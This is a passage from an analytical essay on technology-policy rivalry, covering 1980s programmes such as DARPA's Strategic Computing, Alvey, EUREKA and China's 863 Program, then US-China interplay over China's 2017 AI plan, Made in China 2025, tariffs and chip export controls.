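Cooper said this years later to historians commissioned by DARPA, and he may have enjoyed looking shrewd. But his account fits Kahn's changing drafts, and an official gains little by admitting that he oversold a threat to Congress. Other people did fear Japan. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was worried, and Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, recalled that he "got on the horn and started screaming". So although the men who designed Strategic Computing used Japan as a pretext, many of those who paid for it were reacting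 to a threat they believed in. Congress was also financing the largest peacetime rise in defence spending in American history, so Cooper might have got much of his money without the threat from Japan.

### MCC, the companies' version

American companies copied Japan more openly. William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982, partly because of Dertouzos's alarm. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which researchers from competing firms worked together. Companies that sponsored research had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. MCC opened in September 1983 with nineteen members and attracted about $300 million over the next eight years.

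Roland and Shiman describe it as an attempt to get some of the advantages of MITI without direct government intervention. That makes it emulation, though fear of Japan also motivated it. It wasn't strictly a counter-plan, since no government adopted it, and many founding members disliked the idea of taking public money because of the red tape. Congress did help in 1984 by cutting by two-thirds the damages that joint research ventures risked under antitrust law.

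### What the programmes delivered

None of these plans produced the thinking machines that had caused the alarm. Japan's project produced prototype parallel computers and useful work on logic programming, but it failed commercially. Treleaven still judged it a success. He said its achievements included the plan itself and the change it brought to European research, where companies and universities had previously had little contact.

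DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on its programme between 1983 and 1993. Roland and Shiman credit the programme with some remarkable technical successes but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA's managers dropped its weak parts and continued the strong ones under the name "high performance computing". MCC closed in 2000.

By 1987 Alvey's directors had committed £150 million to 115 firms and 198 projects. Keliher thought that large defence and telecommunications companies had steered the programme towards their own short-term interests and had become more dependent on the state. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* was more favourable, and reported that the programme was praised for attracting top scientists back to Britain. A former official evaluator wrote in the University of Manchester's *To Every Thing There Is a Season* (2018) that it remained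 the largest programme of its kind in the country.

The backers of these programmes made plans before they knew what Japan would build. In 1986, when the Fifth Generation project was half finished, a committee sponsored by British industry was already discussing what should follow Alvey.

### Star Wars, EUREKA and the 863 Program

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that he would speed up work on defences against ballistic missiles. The programme was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative, but most people called it Star Wars. According to Roland and Shiman, officials put it together from $1.6 billion of existing research across the government and added $400 million of new money to reach a total that seemed to match Reagan's rhetoric. Cooper and DeLauer doubted that it could work, but foreign governments could hardly assume in their planning that it would fail.

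In March 1985 the United States invited its allies to take part in Reagan's Star Wars programme. France replied in April with EUREKA, a plan for European companies and laboratories to develop civilian technology together, and seventeen countries founded it in Paris that July. France was less worried about missiles than about losing Europe's best engineers to American contracts. EUREKA was therefore a reaction to an ally, prompted by concern for European industry. It borrowed almost nothing from Reagan's programme. Companies proposed their own projects, and governments decided whether to help pay for them. ESPRIT had already accustomed large European firms to joint research, so more joint research was likely even without Star Wars. Britain and West Germany joined EUREKA and also signed agreements to work on Star Wars, which suggests that neither government saw the European scheme as a way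 of opposing the American one.

In March 1986 four senior Chinese scientists (Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun) wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, urging investment in strategically important technology. Deng endorsed the idea, and in November the government launched what became the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter. It covered seven fields, including biology and new energy.

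People often describe the programme as China's answer to Star Wars. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) partly supports this, reporting that officials and scientists discussed possible responses to Reagan's initiative at a July 1985 meeting about a Chinese space station. But the case that Ren Xinmin, a leading space scientist, made there for a station reflected emulation more than fear of an American missile shield. He argued that China needed one as a symbol of global power and would fall further behind the other space powers without it.

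The official accounts are vaguer about the letter. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* attributes it to "the global challenges of new technology revolution and competition" and names no foreign programme. China Daily connects Star Wars with the 1985 meeting but not with the letter, and neither account quotes what the scientists wrote. The Chinese title of their proposal refers to following foreign strategic high technology, so they were plainly looking abroad. But the official accounts don't show how openly the scientists named Star Wars or EUREKA, and a ministry describing a national success has little reason to present it as a reply to an American president. Most of the programme had nothing to do with missile defence, so emulation is the best explanation, with Reagan's announcement perhaps adding urgency.

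### The five tests applied

| Programme | Do the dates fit? | Did its backers name the rival? | Borrowed content | Testimony | Coming anyway? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missile build-up | Yes | Yes, constantly | Little | Officials stopped claiming a gap in 1961 | Partly; missiles were already in development | Reaction to an overestimate |
| Alvey | Partly; lobbying began before Tokyo | Alvey did; ministers mostly when pressed | Mainly from ESPRIT | Interviewees described a fight over research cuts | Probably, on a smaller scale | Pretext for the first lobbyists, reaction for the delegates |
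| ESPRIT | No; it began in 1979 | As a commercial competitor | None from the Fifth Generation | Keliher cites evidence to a Lords committee denying a link | Yes | Response to lost markets, not to Japan's plan |
| Strategic Computing | Yes, but Kahn already wanted it | Japan, then the Soviet Union | An echo in the title | Cooper admitted using Japan | Probably, with less money | Pretext at DARPA, reaction in Congress |
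| MCC | Yes | Yes | Joint research by competing firms | Dertouzos described his alarm | Partly; similar ventures were forming | Emulation, with some fear |
| EUREKA | Yes | More in speeches than in founding texts | Almost none | French officials offered it as a civilian alternative | Partly, because of ESPRIT | Reaction to an ally |
| 863 Program | Yes | Not in the official accounts | Space goals like those of other powers | Little on the letter itself | Partly; space scientists were already lobbying | Mainly emulation |

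Testimony was the most useful evidence for telling these cases apart. Without Cooper's interviews, Strategic Computing would look like a straightforward reaction to Japan's plan, because the dates fit, its first draft cited Japan and its final title echoed the Japanese one. Historians had to wait years for those interviews, and few drafters of recent AI plans have been as frank so far.

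## Did American reports prompt China's AI plan of 2017?

American reports probably helped prompt the plan. The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and nine months later China's State Council issued a national AI plan. The reports seem to have strengthened the case in Beijing for a plan at the highest level of government. They had much less influence on its content, most of which came from work that Chinese engineers and ministries had already begun.

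### The order of events

The first American move that might have influenced China's plan was the Third Offset Strategy, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014. He wanted new technology to keep the American armed forces ahead of their rivals, and Chinese analysts understood AI to be central to the strategy.

In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Google had owned AlphaGo's British maker, DeepMind, since 2014, so the victory also looked American.

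Two White House reports followed in October. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* made general recommendations, and a companion plan covered federal research. A third report, on automation and the economy, came out in December. Most of the Chinese dates below come from *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) and *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017).

| Date | Abroad | China |
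|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Third Offset Strategy | |
| May–July 2015 | | Made in China 2025; Internet Plus |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| April 2016 | | Five-year robotics plan |
| May 2016 | | Three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | | List of fifteen research megaprojects, without AI |
| October 2016 | Two White House reports on AI | |
| December 2016 | White House report on automation | Pan Yunhe's article on "AI 2.0" |
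| February 2017 | | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | | Science minister promises a national AI plan |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top Chinese player | |
| July 2017 | | State Council completes and releases the 2017 plan |

The timing is consistent with American influence. In July 2016, AI was not on China's list of megaprojects, which receive substantial state funding. It was added in February 2017, and the White House reports came out between those dates.

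The Chinese government was planning for AI before the American reports came out. In May 2016, four agencies issued a three-year plan that covered nine areas of technology, from deep learning to driverless cars, and aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Even AlphaGo is unlikely to have prompted the robotics plan, since officials would have had only a month after the match to write it.

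### What the State Council wrote about other countries

The State Council's 2017 plan cites foreign AI plans as one reason China needed its own. In DigiChina's translation, it says the major developed countries were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI, and concludes that China had to raise AI "to the national strategic level".

The drafters named no country in that passage, but few countries had a national AI strategy by then. In a 2017 book, which Ding translates, researchers at Tencent and at an institute under China's industry ministry wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing one. They also wrote that every American move in AI "necessarily affects the fate of all of humanity". Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, later wrote in *On the next decade of artificial intelligence* (Tang, 2020) that the two American reports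 of October had raised AI to the level of national strategy. The State Council had used almost the same words.

China's plan was therefore probably a response to the American reports, at least in a weak sense. But Canada, which had no quarrel with the United States, also adopted an AI strategy in the same period, as one would expect if both it and China were responding to the same advances in technology.

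The State Council also gave reasons other than foreign competition. It wanted a new source of growth as the economy slowed, and better services for an ageing population. Separately, it admitted "a gap" with developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. China could have wanted to close that gap even if no foreign government had published a plan.

The day after the plan's release, Vice-Minister of Science and Technology Li Meng said it was "not aimed at challenging the international status of certain countries" and met China's own needs, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). *Push for AI to strengthen global links* (Zhang, 2017) reports that he also invited Google and Amazon to open research centres in China. Li had good reason to reassure foreigners, and his denial doesn't rule out that the plan emulated the American reports.

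### Did the drafters copy the White House?

The best-known argument that American reports prompted China's plan comes from Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, an analyst who had helped translate the plan. In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they listed four policies from the White House reports and found all four in the Chinese plan. They also saw similarities in "many specific policy details" and suggested that the plan's drafters might as well have had the reports in front of them.

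Most of the four policies also have Chinese precedents, which the accounts by He and Ding make it possible to check.

| Policy in Allen and Kania's list | In the 2017 plan | Earlier Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| Much more long-term investment in research | Long-term support for basic theory and frontier technology | Science plan of 2006, with its own sixteen megaprojects |
| Cooperation between government and companies | Companies choose the technology; government plans, guides and regulates | Training agreements with three robotics companies in 2016 |
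| A supply of skilled people | New AI courses; recruitment of experts from abroad | New robotics courses in 2015; existing schemes to recruit experts |
| Measures against risks and social disruption | Laws, ethical norms, safety supervision and changes to training | No close match |

The first three similarities are weak evidence of copying, because almost any government that wanted an AI industry would fund research, work with companies and train engineers. The fourth is more persuasive. Earlier Chinese plans, as He and Ding describe them, dealt mainly with production and technology, but the State Council, like the White House before it, paid close attention to lost jobs. Allen and Kania gave this similarity more space than any other. Even so, Chinese officials could have met the same worries elsewhere, since newspapers everywhere carried warnings about AI from famous scientists.

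Allen and Kania were also writing to shame the Trump administration, which had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's AI research funding by 10 percent. Their argument was stronger if China had copied a policy that Washington was abandoning, so they had little reason to discuss the plan's Chinese origins at length.

In February 2018, Kania went further, calling the American plans of 2016 "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy (quoted in Metz, 2018, *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*). A resemblance between the texts can't establish that one led to the other, and her use of "seemingly" suggests she knew this. Her section of the translators' analysis in August 2017 had attributed the plan to China's wish to innovate independently and compete internationally, and hadn't mentioned the White House reports.

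The most distinctive technical content came from a Chinese engineer. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, promoted a programme that he called "AI 2.0". In December 2016, Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, recommended five directions for Chinese research:

- turning big data into usable knowledge
- "crowd intelligence", in which many people and machines solve problems together over the internet
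- "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
- systems that join human and machine intelligence
- autonomous machines, such as driverless vehicles

All five are in the State Council's goals for 2020, with "crowd intelligence" translated as "swarm intelligence". Such a specific list is unlikely to have come up twice by chance, and its source was in China.

The plan's numerical targets also appear to have Chinese origins. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to produce more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and one trillion by 2030. Ministries had set similar targets in the robotics plan, which called for making 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020.

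### What Chinese military writers saw in the United States

There is stronger evidence that Chinese specialists, at least those in and around the armed forces, were watching American policy. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the China scholar Jinghan Zeng searched CNKI, China's largest academic database, for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most of the authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count the words.

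Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined, including Russia, Japan, Britain and Israel. Zeng found hardly any Chinese interest in the subject before 2015. That interest grew quickly in 2015 and 2016, after the Third Offset Strategy and then AlphaGo.

Many of these authors thought China was behind and had to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defence University, argued in 2016 that a country could catch up in mechanised warfare by updating its equipment, but that AI was different: "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up". Wang Li, who worked for a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the Third Offset Strategy was meant to widen the gap with potential opponents. A few authors were more cautious. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could do the army more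 harm than good.

Zeng concludes that these writers saw the United States as both a threat and a model. An officer who fears an American weapon has good reason to study how the Americans developed it.

The way Zeng chose his articles limits what they can show about the 2017 plan. Requiring "military" in the title leaves out the civilian economists, engineers and officials who wrote about AI for factories, hospitals and cities, which take up much more of the plan than defence does. It also favours enthusiasts, since people who expect little from military AI seldom write articles about it. Zeng used only openly available work, and he says the articles do not represent the Chinese military's official position. Many came out after July 2017, too late to have influenced the plan.

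He also doesn't compare his results with those from another country. Military writers in France or India probably also mention the United States more than any other country, because it has the most powerful armed forces in the world. A count of names therefore can't show whether Chinese writers are unusually preoccupied with the United States.

Zeng nevertheless writes that China "swiftly emulated" the White House's approach when it issued the 2017 plan. He cites Allen and Kania for the similarity between the documents, so his study doesn't independently confirm their comparison. He also cites three Chinese articles that describe the White House reports as showing that the United States intended to make AI a national strategy. The articles date from 2017 and 2018, and at least one was published after the plan.

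His evidence is better for the Third Offset Strategy. Ding also reports that the Chinese military responded to it by changing its modernisation plans to invest more in AI. The passages on military command and defence equipment in the 2017 plan may therefore partly reflect Hagel's strategy, but they are a small part of a mostly civilian document.

### AlphaGo and the people who advised on the plan

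Two professors who had consulted with the Chinese government on AI gave the credit to AlphaGo when Mozur (2017) interviewed them for *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. They said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound effect on Chinese politicians, and they described AlphaGo as a sort of Sputnik moment that opened the way for new funding.

Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* repeated the comparison within days, and Ding repeated it the following year. Both relied on Mozur's article, which based the comparison on two people he didn't name, so they aren't independent evidence for it. Zha Hongbin, a professor at Peking University, spoke on the record and was more restrained. He told Mozur and Markoff (2017), in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*, that government discussions became "much wider and more concrete" after AlphaGo, and that a new project on brain-inspired computing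 soon followed. His wording implies that the discussions had started before AlphaGo.

Harvard's Belfer Center gives a more dramatic account, in which President Xi Jinping reacted personally to the defeat of the world's Go champion and then set the plan's targets. It cites *AI Superpowers*, a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In the extract published by the Asia Society, however, Lee describes AlphaGo as a Sputnik moment for people working in Beijing's technology district. Xi was also interested in AI earlier. Li Deyi, a Chinese AI researcher, recalled in Zhejiang Online's *The Next 15 to 20 Years Will Be the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that Xi had talked about AI and robots to the country's leading scientists in 2014. If the champion in the Belfer Center's account is Ke Jie, the order of events is also wrong, because the science minister had promised a national AI plan two months before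 Ke's defeat.

AlphaGo still seems to have mattered more to officials than any American document did. According to Ding, the biggest spike in Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 came right after the match with Lee, though another large spike coincided with the first White House report. In April 2016 military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making. But AlphaGo was a company's achievement, so a plan prompted by it would be a reaction to foreign technology, not necessarily to American strategy.

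Pan is the most useful source because he argued for a Chinese programme before the plan and later headed the 27-member committee that advised on carrying it out, as listed in CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. His 2016 article gives both foreign and domestic reasons. He cited AlphaGo and a report that large American technology companies had bought about 140 young AI firms since 2011. At home, more than 330 cities had "intelligent city" projects under way, and manufacturers needed better machines. He also used Japan's Fifth Generation computer as a warning, because he thought its failure showed that innovation and software should drive AI, with hardware in support.

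Pan didn't mention the White House reports, although he was still adding references on 10 December, about two months after the first two came out. He came closest when he remarked that "political organizations" had become interested in AI. He clearly didn't need the reports to make his case, but he was writing for an international engineering journal and may have put it differently to Chinese leaders, for whom American policy would have been a stronger argument.

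He and other advisers retold the story in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). They said they had been involved in various stages of the plan, and dated it "2015–2030". If the work started in 2015, it began before both AlphaGo's victory over Lee and the White House reports. They also thanked the engineering academy's consulting project "AI 2.0 in China", which fits the evidence from Pan's five research directions.

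### Would China have had a plan anyway?

Ding argues that the State Council formalised work already in progress. Local governments and companies had their own AI plans, and a month before the national plan, the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the industry. He traces the plan's emphasis on Chinese innovation and frontier technology to the science plan of 2006. He does think that American strategy was a reference point for the drafters and may partly have inspired the way they wrote the plan. But he warns that Americans who find their own influence in a Chinese document may be assuming that Chinese officials think as they do.

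In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the plan's translators gave different reasons for it. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called it "a legacy of central planning" and compared its many aims to a list for Santa. He thought foreigners focused too much on how Chinese plans affected them, while officials in Beijing were thinking about problems such as the cost of health care in an ageing country.

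Paul Triolo and Graham Webster wrote that the plan was "clearly driven" by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. Ding's account of the ministries supports them. The three-year plan of May 2016 had divided responsibility for AI among four agencies. A year later, the State Council put the office for carrying out the 2017 plan in the science ministry and left out the other three agencies. Those three soon joined, and the office eventually had members from fifteen bodies.

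The White House reports would have given a ministry in that position a useful pretext, much as Japan's computer project gave DARPA one. But no official has admitted to using them that way, so this remains a guess.

The Carnegie Endowment also stresses domestic causes, but adds that Chinese leaders saw AI as a field where the state could help close the technological gap with the United States. That ambition was older than the White House reports and would have survived without them.

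China would very likely have adopted some national AI plan by about 2018 even if the White House had published nothing. That plan might have come from a group of ministries, like the plan of May 2016, and carried less weight with local officials than one from the State Council. The American reports probably helped secure the State Council's backing, because AI's supporters could use them to argue that other governments already treated AI as national strategy.

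Knowing when Pan's academy proposed "AI 2.0" as a megaproject would help to show how large that difference was. The proposal came at some point before February 2017. If it came before October 2016, the American reports can at most have helped a proposal that had already been made. They would be a much more plausible trigger if it came the following winter.

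## How did Washington use China's plans, and how did Beijing react?

American officials began citing Chinese plans heavily in 2018, starting with Made in China 2025. China's State Council had issued this industrial plan in May 2015 to modernise ten industries, including robots, aircraft, electric cars, medicines and computer chips. Bloomberg's *How `Made in China 2025' Frames Trump's Trade Threats* noted that the plan was getting more attention in 2018 than at its launch because President Donald Trump was threatening tariffs on goods from those industries.

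Made in China 2025 owed more to Germany than to the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), Chinese officials modelled it on Industrie 4.0, a German programme for automated "intelligent factories" whose machines use wireless sensors. Laskai, in *Why Does Everyone Hate Made in China 2025?*, writes that the ambition made sense for a country at China's stage of development, since rising wages usually push countries towards more advanced products.

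Chinese officials were emulating a friendly country, but they added features that Germany's programme lacked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is ‘Made in China 2025’ a Threat to Global Trade?* reports that German subsidies were much smaller and went almost entirely to basic research, and that Germany had no targets for replacing imports. China's import targets caused most of the trouble.

### Who set the targets?

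The State Council itself set the best-known target, which was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of "core basic components and key basic materials" by 2025. Some foreign accounts broadened it. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as 70 percent self-sufficiency in high-tech industries, which would include finished products as well as parts.

An advisory body that the government had created to support the plan issued more detailed targets. Its 2015 road map, usually called the Green Book, listed more than 250, based on advice from 48 academics and over 400 people from industry. Chinese firms were to supply half the country's chips by 2020. By 2025 they were to have 70 percent of the domestic market for robots and 80 percent of the market for high-end computer-controlled machine tools.

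China's industry ministry insisted that these detailed quotas were not official policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025) acknowledges that Beijing called the Green Book non-binding, but says observers generally regard it as semi-official because its targets are so specific and because Ma Kai, then a vice premier, publicly endorsed it. Laskai cites the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, which suspected that officials deliberately used such documents to tell companies what to aim for without openly breaking World Trade Organization rules against quotas for replacing foreign technology. According to The China Project's *Made in China 2025*, Chinese officials answered that the targets were "instructive" rather than mandatory and that foreign companies could take part.

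The Green Book's legal status matters much less to a Korean chipmaker with customers in China than to a trade lawyer, because a vice premier's endorsement is enough to make provincial officials and companies seeking subsidies take a target seriously.

### The Section 301 report

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and harmful to American commerce. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative published the results of a Section 301 investigation into China's treatment of foreign technology. Laskai counted 116 mentions or citations of Made in China 2025 in the report, more than one for every two pages, compared with thirteen for China's Cybersecurity Law, a long-standing problem for American companies.

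In April the office recommended a 25 percent duty on goods in 1,300 tariff categories, worth about $50 billion a year. Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR targets China 2025 products in Section 301 tariff recommendations* reports that the office said these goods benefited from the plan. The list included semiconductors and industrial robots, but also textile machinery, which isn't one of the plan's ten industries.

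Trump would probably have imposed tariffs without Made in China 2025. The plan mainly affected which goods the United States taxed first. Trump had long complained about China's trade surplus, and his administration had already put duties on steel, aluminium and solar panels for other reasons. The tariffs also grew well beyond the initial $50 billion, covering roughly $360 billion of Chinese goods by November 2019, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s new industrial policy dismissed as ‘Made in China 2025’ rehash*. Most of the later rounds came after China had retaliated with tariffs, so by then the two governments were responding more to each other's tariffs than to any plan.

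Some of the evidence that worried Washington came after 2015, so its three-year delay in objecting to the plan is less suspicious than it looks. Chinese companies' purchases of American firms peaked in 2016 at more than $45 billion. The same year, Fujian Grand Chip, a nominally private Chinese company, bid for the German machine maker Aixtron shortly after another Chinese company had cancelled a critical order and sent Aixtron's share price tumbling. A national semiconductor fund controlled by Beijing had invested in both Chinese companies. The bid failed after officials intervened. Laskai calls such evidence circumstantial, but it gave foreign governments a reason to reread a plan they had ignored.

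American politicians then used the plan to support wider arguments. A subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) opened a hearing by describing Made in China 2025, then turned to chips, 5G networks and AI, which it had been studying for three and a half years. The following year Senator Rubio's office (2019) argued that opening trade with China had failed American workers, and cited the plan as proof of China's goal. The subcommittee's concern and Rubio's grievance were both at least as old as the plan.

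### A drafter's reply

On 10 April 2018, Xiong (2018), *US misreading Made in China 2025 by design*, replied to the Section 301 report in China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper. Xiong, vice-chairman of the China Federation of Industrial Economics, had helped to write Made in China 2025, and he called it "a development plan, not an industrial policy".

Xiong denied that the government had paid Chinese companies to buy American ones, and said the Chinese companies had chosen to expand abroad as they became more competitive. He also said the technology road map was a research report by some experts, unconnected with "any policy or fund".

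He then described a much gentler plan than the one in the American report. He wrote that the plan's main objective was to make manufacturers act more responsibly, and that the investigators had ignored a large part of it, which dealt with green manufacturing. Since 2015, energy use per unit of output in medium and large factories had fallen by 17 percent.

Xiong's article is valuable as a drafter's account, but he wrote it for foreigners during a trade dispute. He is right that experts compiled the road map, but he doesn't mention Ma Kai's endorsement or the 70 percent target. That target was in the State Council's own document, so he couldn't attribute it to academics. The environmental goals were real, but they don't explain why the parts had to be Chinese.

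His account of the takeovers is harder to judge. Many Chinese companies had sound commercial reasons to buy foreign technology, and the Aixtron bid shows that a state fund had invested in both companies, but not that it gave them orders.

### Beijing stops using the name

*Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message*, a June 2018 Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, found that the state news agency Xinhua had mentioned the plan more than 140 times in Chinese in the first five months of the year, but stopped mentioning it after 5 June. At the earlier rate, Xinhua would have mentioned it nearly twenty times in the three weeks before the report, so the change is unlikely to have been an accident. Three state-media journalists told Reuters that they had instructions not to use the name, though two others had received none.

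In meetings with foreigners, Chinese officials played the plan down and said its most controversial parts were only proposals by academics, much as Xiong had written. A senior Western diplomat told Reuters that some officials thought promoting the plan so loudly had been a mistake. "They won't stop doing it," he said. "The way they talk about it is changing."

In his March 2019 annual report to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, Premier Li Keqiang left out the plan for the first time since its launch.

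### Did the policy change too?

On 28 May 2018, a week before Xinhua stopped mentioning the plan, Xi Jinping gave a speech on innovation that repeated its main ideas without naming it. "Key core technology cannot be demanded, bought or begged," he said. Six weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that depended on them. American pressure may have made Chinese leaders talk less about self-sufficiency while persuading them they needed it more.

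In November 2019, China's main planning agency and 14 other departments issued a new policy to combine manufacturing with modern services. Like Made in China 2025, it had a 2025 deadline, but it didn't list the earlier plan's ten industries, and it relied on bank loans and grants of land instead of direct cash subsidies. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the South China Morning Post that its message was "entirely consistent" with Made in China 2025. Scott Kennedy, another American specialist on China's economy, thought it did not look like a successor. Kennedy seems to be right about the document itself, since it promotes ways of doing business that would suit many industries. But Beijing could continue the old plan without writing a new version.

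State spending is better evidence than either document. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts China's state-led investment in semiconductors at more than $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS and Science Act. The commission also found that China broadly met its targets in about half of the industries, including electric vehicles, ships and medical products. Congress created the commission to watch for security risks in trade with China, so it has some reason to emphasise Chinese success, but it also records clear failures:

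| Green Book target | Result |
|---|---|
| Half of chips from domestic suppliers by 2020 | 16.6 percent in 2020 |
| 80 percent of the domestic market for high-end machine tools by 2025 | About 33 percent |
| 70 percent of the domestic market for robots by 2025 | 52 percent |

Beijing stopped using the plan's name but kept most of the policy. It did relax some of the rules that made foreign carmakers work through joint ventures. Subsidies for machine tools also began to disappear, but that was because local governments preferred to spend on robots.

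The deterrence model, in which a firm response makes a rival ease off, therefore has little support here. The spiral model fits somewhat better, because each side treated the other's measures as a reason for more of its own. But much of China's drive for self-sufficiency was not a response to Washington. A 2006 Chinese science plan had already set the goal of becoming a world leader in science and technology.

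The episode also shows that word counts can mislead as a measure of policy. A researcher tracking Xinhua's references to Made in China 2025 would have recorded a sudden retreat in June 2018, although officials had changed little except the vocabulary.

### The AI plan reaches Washington

The 2017 plan found American readers much faster, partly because a team of specialists published an English translation within two weeks. On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, gave a conference in Washington a timetable for China's rise in AI. He told the audience that the Chinese government itself had said it. The wording in the DigiChina translation is more cautious:

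| Year | State Council | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | China will have caught up |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | China will be better than the United States |
| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | China will dominate the industries of AI |

Schmidt's first line is a fair summary. His second leaves out the word "some", and his third replaces the goal of becoming a centre of innovation with control of an industry. He also presented targets as predictions.

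Calls for an American plan on the same scale followed. *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, described a programme involving 15 central agencies and billions in research money, and said in its title that the United States "Must Match It". Two months later, CNAS's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) warned that accounts of China's progress were "often hyped and sensationalized" and noted that private companies had been active in AI before the government. If companies drove much of China's progress, matching Beijing's plan was a less obvious remedy.

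Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order on 11 February 2019, and the Pentagon published a summary of its own AI strategy the next day. The order directs federal agencies to favour AI in research, data and training. It doesn't name China, although it mentions protecting technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". In its summary, the Pentagon complains about Chinese and Russian investments in military AI but doesn't refer to the State Council's plan.

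The 2017 plan may have had some influence on both documents. It probably helped to bring the order forward, but there is little sign that it determined the order's contents. American critics had been citing the plan for over a year to argue that Washington needed a strategy, and the order's drafters must have known that. But other countries, including Canada, Britain and India, already had strategies too, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

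### From the commission to the chip controls

By 2021, China's plans featured much more prominently in official American arguments. Schmidt now chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress. In its final report, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It thought China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

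The commission's members included executives from technology companies that stood to gain from such spending, but self-interest doesn't explain the whole report. The controls it proposed on equipment exports would reduce American manufacturers' sales.

In October 2022 President Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Transformer traces the commission's influence partly through people such as Jason Matheny, a former member who was among the officials who did the key work on the controls. The article also attributes the controls partly to a fear that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance. It is doubtful that this was the main reason in 2022, since the article also says that key officials became increasingly worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, a month after the controls.

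When the Commerce Department announced the export controls, it chiefly cited China's military modernisation, supercomputers and surveillance, but the 2017 plan was also part of its case. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, said that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030". The date comes from the State Council's plan, and her wording is closer to the Chinese text than Schmidt's was five years earlier.

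Washington therefore treated China's goal as evidence of intent. The goal alone could hardly justify the controls, since several American allies also hoped to lead in AI and Washington was happy to sell them chips. American officials saw China's ambition as a threat because of how they expected its military to use AI.

Beijing answered the controls openly, as it had the American tariffs in 2018, and both exchanges were closer to tit-for-tat than anything in the published strategies. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the next summer it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In China, the controls strengthened the case for Chinese chips, although the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks they probably also delayed the country's most advanced production.

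### "Primary", "premier" or "major"?

The State Council aims to make China a 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. The word 主要 can mean "main" or "major". DigiChina's translators translated the phrase as "the world's primary AI innovation center", while both CNAS commentaries use "premier". It could also be translated as "a major AI innovation centre of the world".

Chinese has no articles and usually doesn't mark plurals, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether the drafters meant one centre or one of several. But they use the same adjective elsewhere in the plan, in 世界主要发达国家, which the same translators render as "the world's major developed countries", plainly a group. In ordinary Chinese, too, the word often describes several leading members of a class. Drafters who wanted to claim first place could have used a stronger word, such as 首要, "foremost". So the Chinese supports "major" at least as well as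 "primary", and "premier" is the hardest of the three to defend.

If China aims to be the primary centre by 2030, its plan requires the United States to lose that position. China could become a major centre while the United States stayed ahead, and some would say China already was one in 2017.

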